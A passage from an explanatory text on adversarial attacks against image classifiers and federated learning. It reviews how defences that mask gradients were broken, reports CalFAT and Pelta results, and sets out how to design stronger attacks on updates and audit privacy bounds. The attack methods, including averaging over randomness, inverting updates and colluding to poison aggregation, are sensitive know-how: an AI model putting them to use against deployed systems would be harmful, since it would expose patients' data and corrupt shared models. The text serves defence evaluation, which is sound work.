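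*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that use randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is 0.1 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient then has the right sign only 54% of the time, compared with 69% for the average of 25 gradients and 98% for the average of 400. The attacker therefore averages over the randomness at every step, a method called expectation over transformation.

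*Vanishing and exploding gradients* come from defences that process the input many times before classifying it. If each of 20 passes halves the gradient, about a millionth of it is left. Some of these defences replace the input with a similar image that a generative model could have produced. The attacker can reparameterise the problem by searching over the generator's inputs instead of over pixels. The defence should leave the generated images unchanged, so the attacker no longer needs a gradient through the repeated passes.

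Athalye and colleagues applied these remedies to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The table shows four of these defences, which their developers had tested on different datasets.

| Defence | What hid the gradient | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
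|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros) | A step with no slope | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Steps with no slope, some of them random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (replaces an image with a more probable one) | Many repeated passes | 46% | 9% |

The inventors of random resizing had considered an attack that averages over more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Defense-GAN, which looks for the closest image that a generator can produce, was a partial exception. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images that the generator itself could produce, so a perfect search would have returned them unchanged. The actual search was imperfect, and many of the images no longer fooled the classifier after passing through it.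 A second attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 0.031. Combining adversarial training with thermometer encoding had appeared to raise accuracy to 80%, but it kept only 30% under the new attack. The combination was less robust than adversarial training alone because the model had trained against a weak attack.

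### Attackers who already hold the model

A company that offers a model over the internet can keep the weights secret, so an outside attacker has to estimate gradients or do without them. A participant in federated learning already has the weights. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim and Madaan, 2022) gives the example of a participant who wants to get messages past another participant's spam filter. Clipping, secure aggregation and robust aggregation don't prevent this kind of attack.

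Kim and Madaan report that federated adversarial training gives limited protection against such attacks. Combining it with personalised models, which differ between participants, raised robustness by a further 60% in relative terms. A rise from 20% to 32% would count as 60%, so the figure doesn't show how many attacks still succeed. Personalisation probably helps partly because an attack computed on the attacker's model works less well on the victim's. If so, the victim's model may have fewer weaknesses, or the attacker may just be worse at finding them.

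### Adversarial training with skewed labels

In federated adversarial training, each hospital makes adversarial versions of its own scans and trains on those. It looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + change, y)

where the maximum covers all permitted changes to the scan x, and y is the correct diagnosis. In practice, PGD only approximates the maximum.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *CalFAT* with five clients that all took part in every round, dividing each class of CIFAR-10 among them at α = 0.1. With ordinary federated adversarial training, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 26.7%, compared with 42.2% when the data were IID. They attribute much of the problem to local models learning the local mix of classes. For example, if 90% of a hospital's scans are benign, its model learns to favour "benign" when a scan is ambiguous, while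 a cancer centre's model, trained on mostly malignant scans, learns to favour "malignant".

Their remedy adds log πᵧ to the model's score for each class y during local training, where πᵧ is that class's share of the hospital's data. In the example, this gives "benign" an advantage of ln 9, or about 2.2. The added term accounts for the local mix of diagnoses, so the model doesn't have to learn it, and the hospitals' models become more alike.

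| Test on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary federated adversarial training | CalFAT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 47.0% | 64.7% | 17.7 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 26.7% | 31.1% | 4.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 20 steps | 24.4% | 24.7% | 0.3 |
| AutoAttack (several attacks combined) | 22.5% | 22.9% | 0.4 |

CalFAT greatly improved accuracy on unaltered images, but its gain in robustness was ten times as large under PGD as under AutoAttack. Hidden gradients are probably not the main reason for this gap, because the gain had already disappeared under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also follows gradients but with a different objective.

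Even the gain of 0.4 points is uncertain. Chen and colleagues report CalFAT's accuracy under AutoAttack twice for each of three other levels of skew, and the two sets of figures differ. At α = 0.05, for example, accuracy is 25.7% in one set and 20.4% in the other, although the corresponding figures for unaltered images and PGD are almost identical. If the lower set is right, CalFAT did worse than its best competitor at all three levels.

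Averages also hide large differences between classes. Chen and colleagues gave each client the same well-trained model, had the client train it locally for one pass, and tested each resulting model on all ten classes. With the best competing method, every client's model scored 0% on several classes. With CalFAT, one client's model averaged 28.1% accuracy under attack but only 1.2% on one class. A hospital's model could likewise have an acceptable average but be just as vulnerable on a rare diagnosis.

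*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) reports that, in tests with five and ten clients, sharing some IID data among the clients improved accuracy both with and without an attack. Hospitals using this method would need a public dataset or records they are allowed to pool.

Adversarial training may also increase the risk from the server. Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni (2023), in *Pelta*, point to research showing that a server can reconstruct the features of an input more closely when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Adversarial examples are designed to lower that probability. The server would recover the altered scan, which looks almost the same as the original.

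### Shielding gradients in trusted hardware

Queyrut and colleagues propose Pelta, a defence that hides part of the model from the participant who runs it. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes a = 2x₁ − x₂ from two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the error rises by 0.5 for every unit increase in a. By the chain rule, the gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the first pixel and −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 for the second. Pelta keeps the weights 2 and −1 and the value of a in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the rest of the device cannot read. The attacker still sees the 0.5 but doesn't know which pixels to change.

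These protected areas are small, up to 30 MB in some cases, while many modern models exceed 500 MB. Pelta therefore hides only the first few operations. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023) simulated Pelta on several image models, using images that each model had classified correctly. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

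| Model | PGD, no shield | PGD, shield | Auto-PGD, no shield | Auto-PGD, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 0% | 81.3% | 0% | 57.1% |

The more sophisticated attack did considerably more damage despite the shield, so the PGD figures overstated the protection. Both attacks were also seriously handicapped because the attacker replaced the hidden operations with a random transformation instead of a trained approximation. The attacker could, for example, train an approximation by running its own scans through the device, recording the first values outside the protected area, and teaching a small network to predict them. The first Pelta paper leaves trained approximations to future work. It also leaves open what happens if the attacker uses the first layers of a public model, which may be close to the hidden ones if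 the hospitals started from a public model.

Queyrut and colleagues argue that a real attacker has limited time before the next version of the model replaces the current one. That may be true during training, but hospitals could use the finished model for years. Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. A model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

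Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that Pelta does not defend against black-box attacks, which use only the model's answers. They describe it as a gradient masking scheme, and the term also fits in its critical sense, because the model still makes the same mistakes on the same altered scans even if the hardware keeps the gradient secret.

### Masking by accident

A defence can mask gradients even if nobody intended it to. After PGD stalled on the network trained with heavy noise and loose clipping, Boenisch and colleagues tested that network with the boundary attack, which needs no gradients. The attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original image, keeping only changes that leave it misclassified.

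With σ = 2 and C = 10, this attack fooled the network on 98.3% of images, using changes with a total length of at most 1. It fooled the same network trained without differential privacy on only 19.1% of images. The network that had seemed to resist PGD was therefore among the easiest to fool. With the same noise multiplier but tighter clipping (C = 1), the attack succeeded on 22.6% of images, so differential privacy did not always have such a large effect.

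Boenisch and colleagues then chose settings to provoke masking. In the three resulting models, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large. These experiments used small networks and handwritten digits, with all the data in one place. They concern mistakes on altered inputs, so they cast no doubt on the privacy guarantee for the training records.

### Warning signs and their limits

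Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats one with many steps | Further steps should help the attacker |
| An attack without gradients beats one that uses them | Extra information should help too |
| An attack with no limit on the change still fails | It could replace the whole image with one from another class |
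| Random search finds errors that the gradient attack misses | The gradient should be a better guide than chance |
| Allowing larger changes does not increase success | The attacker may still use any of the smaller changes |

Boenisch and colleagues add two more signs of masking: extra attack steps stop helping, and adversarial examples made on a similar model work better than a direct attack. A masked model may not show every sign. On their three deliberately masked models, an attack with no limit on how much it could change the input succeeded every time, as it would on an unmasked model, but other signs revealed the masking.

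Some researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) refuted this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Their counterexample was parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. Its inventors had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues added it to a ResNet-50 that they trained adversarially on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, and attacked the model with ten-step PGD.

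| Permitted change per pixel | Without the noise defence | With it, ordinary PGD | With it, PGD averaged over 25 random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

Against ordinary PGD, the noise appeared to add 5 to 10 percentage points of accuracy. Once the attacker averaged over the noise, the model did worse than it would have without any. All five versions of the defence that Popovic and colleagues tested on this network showed the same reversal. They recommend adding averaged attacks to the checklist, but warn that even the longer list may miss some cases. Passing the checklist is therefore only weak evidence that a defence works, and any warning sign is a reason to improve the attack.

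### Designing the attack on an update

The same methods can test whether a defence stops a server from reading updates or a hospital from poisoning them. The experimenter first needs a claim more specific than "our updates are private", one that an experiment could disprove. For example, the claim might be that a server cannot reconstruct any patient's scan more closely than an average scan resembles it, even if the server knows the code and settings, keeps every update from 100 rounds and has 1,000 similar scans.

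The claim should also list everything the attacker receives. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (2026) examines a language model trained in two connected parts, with decoy rows mixed among the real ones. The defence passed a privacy test that covered only the data sent forward through the model, but the gradients sent back revealed which rows were real. A hospital that tests only its gradients could similarly miss leaks from its batch-normalisation statistics or the size of its dataset.

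**The attacker's objective should include the defence.** In an inversion test, the attacker should prune or round its dummy gradient as the hospital does, approximating any step that has no usable gradient. In a poisoning test, it should run its own copy of the aggregation rule. A successful attack refutes the claim of security, but a failed one may only mean that the search got stuck. For an inversion attack, the experimenter can check this by starting the search at the true record. If the loss there is much lower than anywhere the search reached, the update still contains information about the record, and a better search might find it. If the loss is no lower, the objective may be wrong or the defence may have removed the information, and this check cannot show which.

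To test a defence that uses randomness, the attacker should average its simulated updates over many random draws and combine the real updates from many rounds. If a hospital adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 3 in each round, averaging 100 rounds reduces the standard deviation to 0.3. The actual benefit is smaller because the signal changes as the model learns. If the hospital reuses the same noise, the attacker can cancel it by subtracting one update from another. These tests can reveal randomness that only slows an attacker down, but an attack that fails with 100 draws might still succeed with 10,000.

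A **learned inverter**, a network trained on pairs of records and updates to reconstruct a record from its update, can get past steps that defeat gradient matching. It needs a control, because it may produce a plausible scan without using the update. The experimenter can train a second network on shuffled pairs, in which each record comes with someone else's update. Only the amount by which the first network outperforms the second counts as leakage. An inverter's failure is weaker evidence than its success, particularly for a specialist hospital whose patients differ from those in the training pairs.

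**A test should strengthen the attacker until the defence must fail.** A privacy test should include one record per batch, a single local step, known labels and almost no noise. If the attack cannot recover the record even then, its failure in harder conditions does not show that the defence works. For robust aggregation, the experimenter can let six of ten hospitals collude. If all six send the same value, the median is that value, so if the model survives, the attack was too weak. Once the attack works, the experimenter can restore the realistic conditions one at a time and record which one stops it. That condition provides the protection, though a better attack might get past it. Limits on the attacker's time are especially doubtful protection, because a server can store updates and attack them years later.

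### Choosing what to measure

Results should include the worst-off silo and record as well as averages. Suppose an attack recovers 2% of the scans at nine hospitals and 60% at the tenth. If the hospitals are the same size, the average is 7.8%, which hides the much higher rate at the tenth. Athalye and colleagues suggest counting the most successful attack for each image. Two attacks that each succeed on half the scans together expose all of them if they succeed on different halves.

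The worst result in a large test can also be due to chance. If an attack wrongly flags 1% of records, about 50 out of 5,000 will look exposed when they aren't. The experimenter should therefore select the records that look exposed in one set of training runs and test them again in another. A repeated failure shows that a particular patient is at risk, but good results for the tested records don't guarantee that an unusual patient added later will be safe.

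The tests should vary α from 100 (nearly equal shares) to 0.1 (strong skew), with several random divisions at each value, and experimenters should state how they divided the data. Accuracy often falls with skew even without an attack, so each attacked result needs an unattacked one at the same α for comparison. Varying α can show at what level of skew a defence stops working or starts to harm specialised hospitals. Testing the effects of different scanners or doctors' grading habits requires data from real institutions, because varying α cannot reproduce those differences.

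**A new defence should be compared with a simple, tuned baseline at similar accuracy.** The baseline could be clipping with Gaussian noise for privacy, or centred clipping for poisoning, with the radius tuned as carefully as the new method's settings. The comparison of tuned DP-SGD with five heuristic defences used models of similar accuracy. The new defence should also be compared with a version that lacks its distinctive part. Once the attack was strong enough, neither thermometer encoding nor parametric noise injection outperformed the version without it. These comparisons show whether a new method adds anything, but the better of two defences may still be inadequate.

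### Auditing a claimed bound

If a defence comes with a mathematical bound, an experimenter can test whether the software satisfies it. For record-level DP, the experimenter trains many times with a chosen scan and many times without it, then tries to tell the two kinds of run apart. Suppose the claim is ε = 1 with a negligible δ, and the attacker reports that the scan is present in 200 of 1,000 runs with it and 10 of 1,000 runs without it. The true positive rate is 20 times the false positive rate, while ε = 1 allows a factor of only about 2.7. After a reasonable allowance for chance, the factor is still at least about 9.6, which requires an ε of at least 2.3. The claim is therefore false, perhaps because the code adds too little noise or the calculation assumed the wrong sampling rate.

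A bound on influence is easier to audit. If the server clips ten updates to length C and averages them, a test client can send an update a million times longer than C and check that it moves the shared model by no more than C/10. The test should also include infinite and undefined values, which can pass a length check in badly written code.

An audit that finds no violation does not prove that the bound holds. If the attacker in the DP example had scored 2% against 1%, the result would be consistent with ε = 1, but also with a much larger ε and a weak attack.
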